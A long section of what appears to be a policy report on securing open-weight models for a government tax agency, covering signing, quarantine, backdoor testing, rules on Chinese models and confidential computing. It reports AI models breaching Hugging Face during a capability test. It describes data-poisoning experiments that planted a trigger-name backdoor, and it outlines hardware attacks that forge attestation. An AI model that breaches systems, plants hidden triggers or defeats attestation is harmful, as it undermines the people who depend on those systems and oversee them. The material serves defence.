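Most agencies that want an open-weight model will get it from a public host, the largest of which is Hugging Face. In July 2026, the company disclosed an intrusion into its internal systems. OpenAI later found that its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test of their hacking abilities, as Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models and says a check of its published software found nothing wrong.

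This is reassuring, but an agency whose only evidence is the host's investigation must trust the host. If the publisher signed the model before uploading it, the agency can check its own copy without waiting for the investigation.

A signature on a hosted model may come from the host rather than the publisher. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a host could check a publisher's signature on upload, or add its own signature if the model arrives without one. The host's own signature shows only that the files have not changed since they reached the host.

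Signing is also far from universal. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF format, says that NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its own catalogue and that Google was testing signatures on Kaggle, its model host.

If a model is unsigned, an agency can ask the publisher for the model's hashes through another channel, such as a contract or a call to a known contact. Failing that, it can download the model from two hosts and compare the copies, although they would still match if someone had altered the model before it reached either host. In either case, the agency should record the hashes on arrival so it can detect later changes.

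### File formats that run code

Loading some model files can run malicious code before the model produces any output. Many older models are stored in pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding data in memory, and Python carries them out when it opens the file. These instructions can call other functions, including ones that start programs or read passwords. Loading an untrusted pickle file is therefore much like running an untrusted program with the inference server's permissions.

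The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, avoids this. Each file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights themselves, which the loading program copies into memory without running any instructions from the file. A flaw in the loading program could still cause trouble, as it could when opening any file.

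The tax agency should accept only formats that hold nothing but numbers and descriptions of them. If a model exists only as a pickle file, staff can convert it on an isolated machine that has no passwords or agency data, wipe the machine afterwards, and admit only the converted file. PyTorch, the software that most often reads pickle files, now restricts by default what they can do when it loads weights. This restriction is a useful second defence, but it doesn't justify relaxing the rule.

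The rule also has to cover what comes with the weights. Some models need their own Python code to run, and inference programs usually have a setting that allows it. If the agency turns this setting on, it is accepting software that its staff should review like any other.

The delivery company DoorDash told a congressional inquiry that it verifies model files with hashes and permits only secure formats (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). It also treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions, which a hash does not check, as untrusted.

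### Quarantine, scanning and SI-7

The separate zone that the NSA and its partners recommend for new downloads serves as a quarantine. There, staff check the signature, confirm the file formats and scan for malicious code. Scanners look for suspicious instructions in formats such as pickle, and for known malware in any accompanying software. They cannot detect tampering in the weights, because no pattern of numbers means "treat this firm leniently" in every model. Staff therefore also run the agency's test questions before releasing the model from quarantine.

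The whole route then looks like this:

| Step | What the agency can check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher releases the model | Who signed it, and what the publisher says about its training | Bad training data or behaviour that someone planted |
| A host stores it | Very little | A replaced file, if the publisher did not sign |
| The agency downloads it | The signature and every hash | Anything that was wrong before the signing |
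| The model sits in quarantine | File formats, known malicious code, answers to test questions | New kinds of malicious code, or behaviour that needs a rare trigger |
| The agency converts or fine-tunes it | That the original passed, and that the agency has signed the result | Bad fine-tuning data |
| The server loads it | Every hash again, against the reference copy | Changes in memory after loading |

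SI-7, the NIST control on integrity, requires the agency to use tools that detect unauthorised changes and to act when they find one. The moderate baseline adds two requirements. SI-7(1) requires checks at times the agency chooses, and for a model the sensible times are each start-up and each transfer between machines. SI-7(7) makes unauthorised changes part of the agency's incident response, so the agency should report a failed hash check to its security team as well as log it. SI-7(15), which requires cryptographic authentication of software before installation, is only in the high baseline. The tax agency's fine-tuned assistant is a moderate-impact system, so the agency could meet its baseline by comparing hashes, without ever checking a publisher's signature. The agency would be wise to add SI-7(15) and apply it to weights as well as software.

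The publisher's manifest does not cover the agency's system prompt, the inference software or any settings the agency has changed, all of which affect how the assistant behaves. The agency needs its own manifest for these, signed again after each approved change. RAND also recommends version monitoring for deployed weights. This would catch an administrator who restored last year's model, whose files would still match the hashes in last year's manifest.

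Checking at every start-up adds several minutes for an 800 GB model, unless the server calculates the hashes as it reads the files into memory. A failed check also stops the assistant unless a second server has a verified copy. Staff should resist the temptation to switch off the check during the filing season.

File checks cannot detect changes to weights already in memory. An attacker who controls the running server could alter the weights after the check has passed. Preventing this requires other protections, such as confidential computing.

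### Provenance and bills of materials

SI-7 deals with what happens to a model after the agency has a trusted copy. SR-4, the control on provenance, asks where the copy came from and who has handled it since. Agencies already keep software bills of materials, which are lists of the components in a program. A bill of materials for AI adds the model and its data, and two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for both. For the fine-tuned tax assistant, it might read:

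| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Trinity Large, with its version and the hash of its manifest | The agency can check it |
| Publisher | Arcee AI, with its signing identity | The agency can check it |
| Original training data | The publisher's description | The publisher's word |
| Earlier models used in making it | The publisher's description | Mostly the publisher's word |
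| Fine-tuning data | One million tax records, with the date and the hash of the set | The agency's own record |
| Conversions | Four-bit form, with the program and the person responsible | The agency's own record |
| Inference software | vLLM, its libraries and the drivers, with versions | The agency can check it |

An agency is least able to confirm the entries on training data and earlier models, which matter most for hidden behaviour. Maruseac and colleagues want to add some of this information to the signature format, including the sources of training data and the hardware the publisher used. A signature would then prove that the publisher made these statements, which would help in a contract dispute, but not that they are true.

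A bill of materials is still worth keeping. If researchers find a fault in a particular model or dataset, an agency with good records can list every affected system in an afternoon.

### What a valid signature cannot show

A signature shows who published a model and that nobody has changed it since. If the publisher planted a hidden behaviour in the model, or trained it on data that someone else had poisoned, the signature will still be valid. Engineers call a hidden behaviour a backdoor if it appears only when a prompt contains a particular word or feature, known as the trigger.

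Testing suspicious training data on its own can miss an effect that appears when the data is mixed with harmless data, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. Another fresh copy, fine-tuned on the same lists mixed with 100,000 harmless lists for other users, answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it did not.

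The extra training was not the cause, because a model trained on the 5,000 lists for just as many steps still never used German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no harmless ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. The harmless lists apparently tied the German to the name Michael by including the same number task without the name. When every example contains both the task and the name, the data provide no way to separate their effects.

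In another of the experiments, the training examples showed a model cheating on its tasks, always under an instruction that told it to cheat. After training on these examples alone, the model gave broadly harmful or hostile answers under that instruction 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. With harmless examples mixed in, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate hardly changed.

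Suppose a contractor sells the tax agency 5,000 sample cases. The agency trains a trial model on them, finds nothing wrong, and adds them to its own tax records for the real training run. In the experiments, this kind of sequence produced a backdoor, so the agency should test the finished model after training on the full mixture. It is unclear how much of this applies to a model the size of Trinity Large. Clarke and colleagues used language models of about eight and four billion parameters, and the effect was strongest when the harmless examples closely matched the poisoned ones. The smaller model also sometimes learned the German behaviour from poisoned data alone, if there was enough of it.

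Testing the finished model is necessary, but it can easily miss a rare trigger. Suppose that the trigger is one of 10,000 possible names, that the model misbehaves 72% of the time when it appears, and that testers try 500 names once each:

(500 ÷ 10,000) × 0.72 = 0.036, or 3.6%

The testers would have less than a one-in-27 chance of seeing anything wrong. They could improve their chances by considering who might want to alter the model. The tax agency has a list of every registered accountancy firm, so it can give the assistant the same return 10,000 times, changing only the firm's name, and look for answers that differ. Inputs that only resemble the trigger may also help, since a similar instruction brought out some of the behaviour in the cheating experiment.

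A backdoor triggered by an unusual phrase in a letter, or by a combination of two ordinary features, would probably escape these tests. No test can currently show that a large model has no backdoor, so an agency has to limit what a bad answer can do, for example by having an official approve any decision that closes a case. The publisher's identity also matters more than it would if agencies could find backdoors by inspecting the weights.

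### Rules on Chinese models

Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, found that Alibaba's Qwen models were the largest family on Hugging Face. Price is a large part of the appeal. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API.

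US law on these models is narrower than many descriptions of it. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, archived by AGORA, requires the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, and businesses that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. The secretary of defense had 30 days from the act's passage to order this. For companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in general, the secretary only has to "consider" issuing guidance to exclude AI that poses a risk to national security.

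Likewise, contractors may not use DeepSeek's models in work for the department, but the law bars them from using other Chinese models only if the secretary issues that guidance. The Congressional Research Service's summary and *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a guide from the law firm Freshfields, therefore go further than the text when they describe a ban on all companies from the four countries. The secretary can waive the ban for research, testing, military operations and critical functions. A different section of the act bars DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

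In a separate order, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies such as the tax agency on 24 July 2026 to remove DeepSeek's products and buy no more of them, and made the order public on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. Many contractors now have to find out whether they have supplied or used such products and report any they find within three business days, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). A contractor with no bill of materials would struggle to check.

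On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees called for much broader rules. Their report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, followed a seven-month investigation of how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. It concludes that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the chairmen want to ban Chinese-developed models from all federal information systems and from work on federal contracts. They compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace.

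### Does origin matter if the model runs offline?

The main argument against such a ban is that a downloaded model cannot send data back to its developer. A weights file contains numbers and cannot open a network connection. Only the software that runs it can do that, and the agency chooses that software. If the server has no outside connection, prompts can't reach Beijing, no matter who trained the model.

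Hugging Face's experience supports this. While investigating its intrusion, the company needed a model to analyse the attacker's commands, but the safety filters on commercial APIs blocked its requests, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own machines. Neither the attacker's data nor the passwords and keys it referred to left the company's systems.

Much of the official case against DeepSeek concerns the company's own app and online service, not weights on an agency's server. DHS objects that the company stores data in China, collects personal information when users open accounts, and might pass their prompts to the Chinese government. DHS also warned that the models might contain malware, but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the research DHS cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those flaws are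 poor evidence of malware in the weights, and an agency that accepts only safetensors files has already dealt with most of that risk.

Running a model offline protects confidentiality but not integrity, because a backdoor still works on an isolated server. A backdoored model that writes software for the agency could insert a flaw whenever a certain project name appears, and that software might later run on a machine connected to the internet. A model that can use email or other tools may also be able to reach outside systems directly unless the agency blocks it. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, argues that Chinese models can carry security weaknesses and political bias even if nobody in Beijing takes any action.

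Uren calls the House report "a bit handwavy" on these security risks, since any AI system may have problems that are hard to detect. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, and the public parts of the report do not point to a backdoor in any Chinese model. But an agency can't rely on testing to find a backdoor, so it has to consider who would have a reason to plant one. A Chinese developer answers to a government that could demand a change to the model, and that government is among the OC5 attackers on RAND's scale.

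A sensible rule would depend on the work. An office that uses a Chinese model on an isolated machine to sort published articles runs little risk, but one that uses it to write code for a weapons system, or to decide which tax returns to examine, would give a foreign state an opportunity to interfere that no available test can rule out. A complete ban is easier to enforce, and US agencies can afford American models more easily than a start-up can. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* cites two analysts who consider purchasing rules more workable than a general ban on models that anyone can download.

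An agency can apply a rule based on a model's origin only if it knows the origin, and a signature identifies only the latest publisher. The House report points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If a supplier did not disclose this, an agency with both models' weights could often discover it by comparing them, because fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values. The comparison would not reveal that a company had trained a model from scratch on a Chinese model's answers.

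## How are weights kept secret in storage and in memory?

The tax agency has to keep the weights of its fine-tuned model secret as well as unaltered. Encryption protects the files on disk. Once the server has loaded them, the agency has to rely on confidential computing, whose strength depends on who has physical access to the server.

### Encrypting the stored files

Encryption at rest means that the disk holds only scrambled data, which is useless without the right key. The usual method is AES with a 256-bit key, and it is fast. Asad and Grunseid put the limit for a single core of a current server processor at about 13.9 GB per second:

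800 GB ÷ 13.9 GB per second ≈ 58 seconds

Looking after the key is harder. It is only 32 bytes long, so it is much easier to steal than 800 GB of weights, and anyone who has both the key and the encrypted files has the model. Agencies therefore normally use two keys:

1. A program creates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. A key management service encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key that never leaves the service.
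3. The program stores the wrapped data key beside the weights and erases the readable one.
4. At start-up, the inference server sends the wrapped key to the service, which checks the server's permission, unwraps the key and returns it.

A thief who copies the whole disk gets the encrypted weights and a wrapped key, but can't use either. The agency can change its master key by rewrapping the 32-byte key instead of re-encrypting 800 GB of weights. The service also logs every request, so a request to unwrap the key when no server has restarted is a good sign of an intruder.

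The master key belongs in a hardware security module, a device that encrypts and decrypts internally and does not release its keys. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for such devices and for encryption software, has four levels. At level 2, a device has to show signs of tampering, and at level 3 it has to erase its secrets when someone opens it. NIST scheduled certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026, so an agency that buys a new device should ask for a 140-3 certificate. Each certificate covers particular versions, so a security update can take a device outside its certificate until a laboratory has tested the new version.

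NIST's moderate baseline does not require a hardware store for the keys. The tax agency would have to add that control, SC-28(3), itself.

### Separating people and counting copies

Encryption protects the weights from an administrator only if that administrator cannot get the key. The people who manage storage should be able to copy the files but not request the key, and the people who manage keys should have no access to the files. An outsider would then have to bribe two officials instead of one. In a small agency, one person often does both jobs, or one master account controls both systems, so a single person can still get both the files and the key. Requiring a second person to approve any change to key permissions helps in that case.

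The inference server's account is the only one that needs both the encrypted weight files and the decryption key, so an attacker who takes over the server can get the weights without bribing an insider.

The agency also needs a list of its copies of the weights. After a few months it might have the fine-tuned weights, a four-bit version, a copy on a second server, nightly backups, checkpoints saved during training, and a copy that a tester made and forgot. RAND lists less secure copies among the better routes for an attacker. For each copy, the list should record the location, the data key, who may request that key and when the copy is due for deletion. If every copy has its own data key, staff can make one copy unreadable by destroying its key, even if that copy is on a backup tape that nobody can find.

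### The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key

Keeping keys in a large provider's cloud does not guarantee their safety. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, published its findings on the breach in 2024.

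The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft's services use such keys to sign tokens, small pieces of data that prove a user has logged in. The key let the group make its own tokens, which also worked for government mailboxes because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing these keys by hand after a replacement contributed to a large outage, and it had no automatic system for replacing them. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for more detailed logs and had written its own alert. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had still not established how the group got the key.

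Microsoft's cloud had federal authorization at the time. Encryption at rest did not protect the messages, because an email service decrypts them for anyone with a valid token. A key management service has the same weakness, since it will unwrap the data key for an intruder who can forge a token for the inference server's account.

An agency can't inspect how a provider protects its internal keys, but it can keep its own master key in a device outside the provider's cloud and keep its own log of requests. Before releasing a data key, it can also require evidence about the requesting machine in addition to a valid account. This evidence is part of confidential computing.

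### How confidential computing works

Encryption at rest no longer protects the weights once the inference server has decrypted them, because an intruder who controls the operating system can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing runs the model in an isolated environment that the operating system cannot read, and supplies the data key that decrypts the weights only after checking that environment.

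Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the parts for NVIDIA's two recent generations of GPU. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell includes the B200 and B300. A start-up goes roughly like this:

1. The main processor creates a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment with its own operating system. The processor encrypts this environment's memory with a key that the rest of the server never has. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.
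2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and runs only internal software that NVIDIA has signed. According to ACM Queue, firewalls on Hopper GPUs then block the main processor and neighbouring GPUs from the protected part of the GPU's memory.
3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys and encrypt what they send each other.
4. The hardware measures the software in the virtual machine, which means that it calculates hashes of the software as it loads.
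5. The processor and the GPU sign reports of their measurements and settings. The GPU's signature depends on a key that NVIDIA built into the chip at the factory.
6. A verification service compares the reports with a list of approved values. If they match, the key management service releases the data key.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

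Steps 5 and 6 are attestation. Suppose an intruder changes the tax agency's copy of vLLM so that it writes the weights to an ordinary file. If the agency measures vLLM along with the operating system, the changed program's hash won't match the expected one, and the server won't get the data key. The agency can also check the hash of the weights during the same start-up.

Legitimate updates also change the measurements, so whenever staff patch the inference software or a driver, they have to add the new values to the approved list before the server can restart. This adds work that must fit within a three-day patching deadline.

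Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. If vLLM has a flaw that lets an attacker take control of it with a carefully written request, the attacker can exploit that flaw just as easily inside the isolated environment. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, and a check done only then would miss a break-in an hour later. If the cloud operator runs both the machines and the service that verifies them, the agency still has to trust the operator.

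### Links between chips and memory inside them

The eight GPUs that hold the tax agency's model constantly exchange partial results. On H100s and H200s, these exchanges are not encrypted because NVIDIA left encryption between GPUs out of the eight-GPU mode to improve performance. Blackwell servers encrypt these links for up to eight GPUs. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA says that its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a whole rack. *CloakLM* points out that a model spread over several racks would still send data over an ordinary network. The operator would have to encrypt that traffic separately.

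Accounts differ on whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid describe them as encrypted there. But Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the H100, write that code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory while the GPU works on them. *CloakLM* likewise reports that the hardware in both Hopper and Blackwell controls who may read the memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. The firewalls that ACM Queue describes fit this second account, and an agency should plan on the weights being unencrypted in GPU memory. Reading that memory directly would mean opening the chip's package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

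NVIDIA keeps most of the design closed, so Gu and colleagues had to work much of this out by experiment. They found the system complex and hard to inspect, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA. An agency that uses confidential computing therefore trusts NVIDIA, and Intel or AMD, largely without being able to check their work.

### Whom it protects from whom

Confidential computing protects whoever controls the data key from whoever runs the machine. The result is different in each of the three ways in which governments obtain models:

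| Arrangement | Who controls the key | What the hardware protects | Whom it does not protect against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency runs its own model on rented machines | The agency | The agency's weights and prompts, from the cloud operator | Anyone who breaks into the inference software |
| A developer installs a closed model on the agency's machines | The developer | The developer's weights, from the agency's administrators | An agency that is prepared to tamper with its own hardware |
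| The agency uses a developer's service in a government cloud | The developer | The developer's weights and the agency's prompts, from the cloud operator | The developer, as far as the agency's prompts are concerned |

In all three cases, the operator can still switch the machine off. Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing doesn't address availability at all.

When a developer installs a closed model, the agency's prompts go into an environment that the agency cannot inspect. If the developer's software stored copies of them, the agency's administrators could not see this in the server's memory. The agency controls the network, so it can stop the software from sending anything out. It should also ask to review the software before it agrees to the measurements.

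An agency that uses a developer's service usually has no way to verify the software running on the developer's servers. In 2024, Apple published a way for users of its Private Cloud Compute to do this. It lists the measurements of its server software in a public log, and a customer's device encrypts each request so that only a server running listed software can read it. Outside researchers can inspect that software. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published general design principles for confidential inference that cover users' data and the developer's weights. A government customer could ask a developer for a public log like Apple's, or for a private one that only its assessors can see.

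*EnclaveX* (2026) describes a design that adds attestation around existing inference software without otherwise changing it. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200, the design ran as fast as a confidential virtual machine without the additions. The agency would still have the overhead of the confidential virtual machine itself.

### What it costs in speed

Four groups have published measurements on GPUs that agencies might use. Asad and Grunseid ran the same tests on one B200 server with confidential mode on and off. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a single H100 from Google Cloud, which is closer to what a small agency might do. Chrapek and Copik (2025) also tested the H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference*, and NVIDIA tested its own B300.

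| GPU | Source | Model and set-up | Fall in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Wang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, one rented GPU | 15.0% |
| H100 | Wang and colleagues | 30 billion parameters, one rented GPU | 17.5% |
| H100 | Chrapek and Copik | Less with larger batches and longer inputs | 4–8% |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | 8 billion parameters, one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
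| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion parameters, eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| B300 | NVIDIA | 397 billion parameters, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |

Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for the same tests because they divide by the slower speed. Their figures show how much extra capacity a buyer would need to make up for the loss. For example, an agency running the 30-billion-parameter model would need about 21% more machines to serve the same number of people.

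Most of the variation comes from software. GPUs do their arithmetic as fast in confidential mode as in normal mode, but each command from the main processor takes longer because of the encryption. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per command instead of 3.45. In their test of a 9-billion-parameter model on vLLM, the main processor sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

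185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The delay added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51, and throughput fell by a third. Software that bundles commands avoids most of this delay. For a large model, the remaining slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs. The 229-billion-parameter model lost only about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and ran at 94% of its normal speed on eight.

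Asad and Grunseid's company sells confidential computing and NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so both have an interest in reporting small performance losses. NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but its own results range from 92.5% to 99%. Still, both describe their set-ups in detail, and Asad and Grunseid also publish their unflattering results for standard software. An agency that installs standard software and changes nothing should expect a loss closer to Wang's figures, or worse.

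The averages can understate the capacity needed in busy periods. On the rented H100, the 30-billion-parameter model's throughput in confidential mode levelled off at 32 simultaneous requests, with a maximum of 0.84 requests per second. In normal mode, throughput kept rising until about 40 simultaneous requests and reached 1.01 per second. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity and then testing with real traffic. A tax office that tested its assistant only in a quiet month could find it overloaded in the filing season.

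Loading also takes longer. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data moved from the main processor to a GPU at 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 GB normally. If the tax agency's eight GPUs each loaded 100 GB at the same time, the transfer would take about 29 seconds instead of two, which is short compared with the time needed to read 800 GB from storage. Confidential mode also disables some tools for timing and profiling a GPU's work, because they could leak protected data. Without them, staff will find it harder to work out why a server is slow.

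None of these drawbacks justifies leaving a secret model unprotected. For an unmodified open-weight model, the case for protection depends entirely on how sensitive the prompts are.

### What researchers broke in 2025 and 2026

The more serious doubt is whether the isolation holds. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, attached it between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted traffic. From the recordings, they recovered the secret key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate attestation reports, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor.

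Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign false reports. The researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software with no protection. In the tax agency's case, the key management service would receive a report that looked valid and send the data key to a machine that the attacker could read.

The manufacturers do not intend to fix this in current products:

- Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are outside what its technology is meant to stop. Intel told the researchers that no update could change the memory encryption in existing processors.
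- AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fixes.
- NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* notes that researchers had already published two similar attacks on an older type of memory, so the problem extends beyond one product or one laboratory's technique.

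The manufacturers' position is defensible, since they sell these processors for data centres with guards, but it doesn't match how others describe the technology. Asad and Grunseid list a person with physical access among the threats that confidential computing addresses. Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker may have physical access to the host, and they exclude only the more sophisticated physical attacks. An agency should rely only on the protections that Intel and AMD are prepared to defend.

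Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack that worked every time and could let a malicious cloud operator read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which appears to concern the same flaw, rates it 5.9 out of 10 and lists firmware updates that are available or planned. Another group showed that a malicious operator could infer sensitive data from patterns in how a protected virtual machine uses shared parts of an Intel processor. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), programmers can prevent this by following Intel's programming guidance.

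Some flaws can be fixed with new firmware, so the agency's approved list should specify the corrected firmware as well as the right inference software. The flaw that allows physical attacks on today's processors will remain until those processors are replaced.

### A guarded government data centre or a rented one

In a government's own data centre, guards, cameras and locked racks protect against the physical attacks that Intel's and AMD's confidential computing does not cover. An intruder would have to reach the server, install a device and return for the results. Confidential computing adds protection against people who never enter the room, such as a remote administrator or a hacker who has taken over the operating system.

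In a rented data centre, the operator's staff can reach the machines, and the agency knows about the guards only from the provider's security documents. The device costs less than the $1,000 budget that RAND gives its weakest class of attacker, although using it takes far more skill. The main obstacle is physical access, which a foreign intelligence service may be able to get by having one technician hired. Confidential computing still protects a rented server against network break-ins and curious administrators elsewhere in the company, but it should not be the only protection for an intelligence service's fine-tuned weights against a state attacker.

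Chuang and colleagues suggest two remedies: verifying that a machine is in a secure location, and releasing secrets only to processors on a list. An agency that owns its servers can easily do the second by recording each processor's identity on delivery and releasing the data key only to those processors. It would then reject a report signed with a key from a processor bought second-hand. An agency that rents servers has to get the list from the operator, so it must still partly trust the operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

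When a closed model is installed on government premises, the developer wants to keep its weights secret from the agency itself, which owns the building and can examine the hardware for as long as it likes. A government that wanted the weights could probably get them. The sealed hardware that RAND hoped industry would develop would have to withstand attacks by its own owner, and the makers of current processors do not promise that. Until such hardware exists, the developer relies mainly on its contract, on inspections and on the government's interest in remaining a customer.

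### CloakLM: scattering the weights

*CloakLM* (June 2026) addresses a narrower threat, in which an attacker obtains a raw copy of a GPU's memory, or of the traffic to it, without going through the server's software. Inference programs normally store weights in long unbroken stretches of memory, in the order the model uses them, so a raw copy is easy to put back together.

The CloakLM software loads the model's layers in a random order and spreads each one over 2 MB memory pages in unrelated places. It also fills the link to the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it. The server keeps a map of where everything is, so the model's answers don't change.

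Jain, Go and Mahajan developed CloakLM at Georgia Tech and tested it on NVIDIA L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. From ordinary GPU memory, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. To test an attack that listens to the link, they simulated the listening device and used a small yes-or-no classifier as the target. CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, no better than chance.

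The scattering did not measurably slow normal use. The meaningless traffic added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to loading time, which would be almost 15 minutes for an 800 GB model if the rate stayed the same.

CloakLM assumes that the server's operating system, drivers and virtual machine software are fully trustworthy. An intruder who controls them can read the map. Confidential computing assumes that the host's software may be hostile, so CloakLM can supplement it but not replace it. CloakLM is designed to make theft difficult rather than impossible.

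It would probably protect the tax agency less than the tests suggest. Fine-tuning barely changed most of the agency's weights, so a thief with a scattered copy could compare each page with the public Trinity Large weights and work out where it belongs. In the tests, the attacker had the model's architecture and a correct answer to check against, but not a nearly identical set of weights.

### Talaria: splitting the work

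*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) describes Talaria, which is designed to let customers use a developer's model in a cloud without showing their prompts to the cloud provider or seeing the weights themselves. The provider's GPUs do all the multiplications that involve weights, and a confidential virtual machine that the customer controls does everything else, including turning the prompt into numbers and choosing each token of the answer.

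The customer's side hides its numbers by adding a random mask before it sends them. If the prompt's numbers are E, the mask is M and the weights are W, then the provider receives E + M and returns:

(E + M) × W = EW + MW

The customer subtracts MW and is left with EW, the result it wanted. As an example with single numbers, suppose E is 5, M is 100 and W is 3. The provider sees 105 and returns 315, and the customer subtracts 300 to get 15.

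The customer must know MW to subtract it, but must not learn the weights, W. During set-up, the customer sends the provider a table of random numbers, and the provider returns the table multiplied by W. The customer makes each later mask, M, by combining rows of the random table in secret proportions, then combines rows of the returned table in the same proportions to get MW. The tables have fewer rows than W, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit what the customer has seen.

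In tests with models of up to 70 billion parameters, the best of three existing attacks recovered more than 97% of the words in unprotected prompts and answers, but about 1.3% when Talaria protected them. Talaria didn't change the models' answers. It was also faster than the other designs based on confidential virtual machines, particularly with many users, but it can't combine different customers' prompts as efficiently as an unprotected service can.

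The design has a weakness that these attacks were not built to exploit. The provider knows the first table, and every mask is a mixture of its rows. If the table has fewer rows than the prompt's vectors have dimensions, some directions are never masked, and the provider can calculate which ones. With three dimensions and two rows, for example, all the masks lie in one plane, and the provider can see the part of E perpendicular to it. Adding rows shrinks the visible part but reveals more about the weights to the customer. The low recovery rates suggest that the leak is hard to use, but an attack designed for it might do better.

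Huang and colleagues assume that both sides follow the procedure and only try to learn from what they receive. They exclude physical attacks and a provider that sends false results. The provider holds the weights in readable form throughout. Talaria could therefore suit an agency that sends taxpayers' details to a developer's service, but it would not help the same agency hide the weights of its own fine-tuned model from a company whose GPUs it rents.

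## Can limits on outgoing traffic stop the theft of weights?

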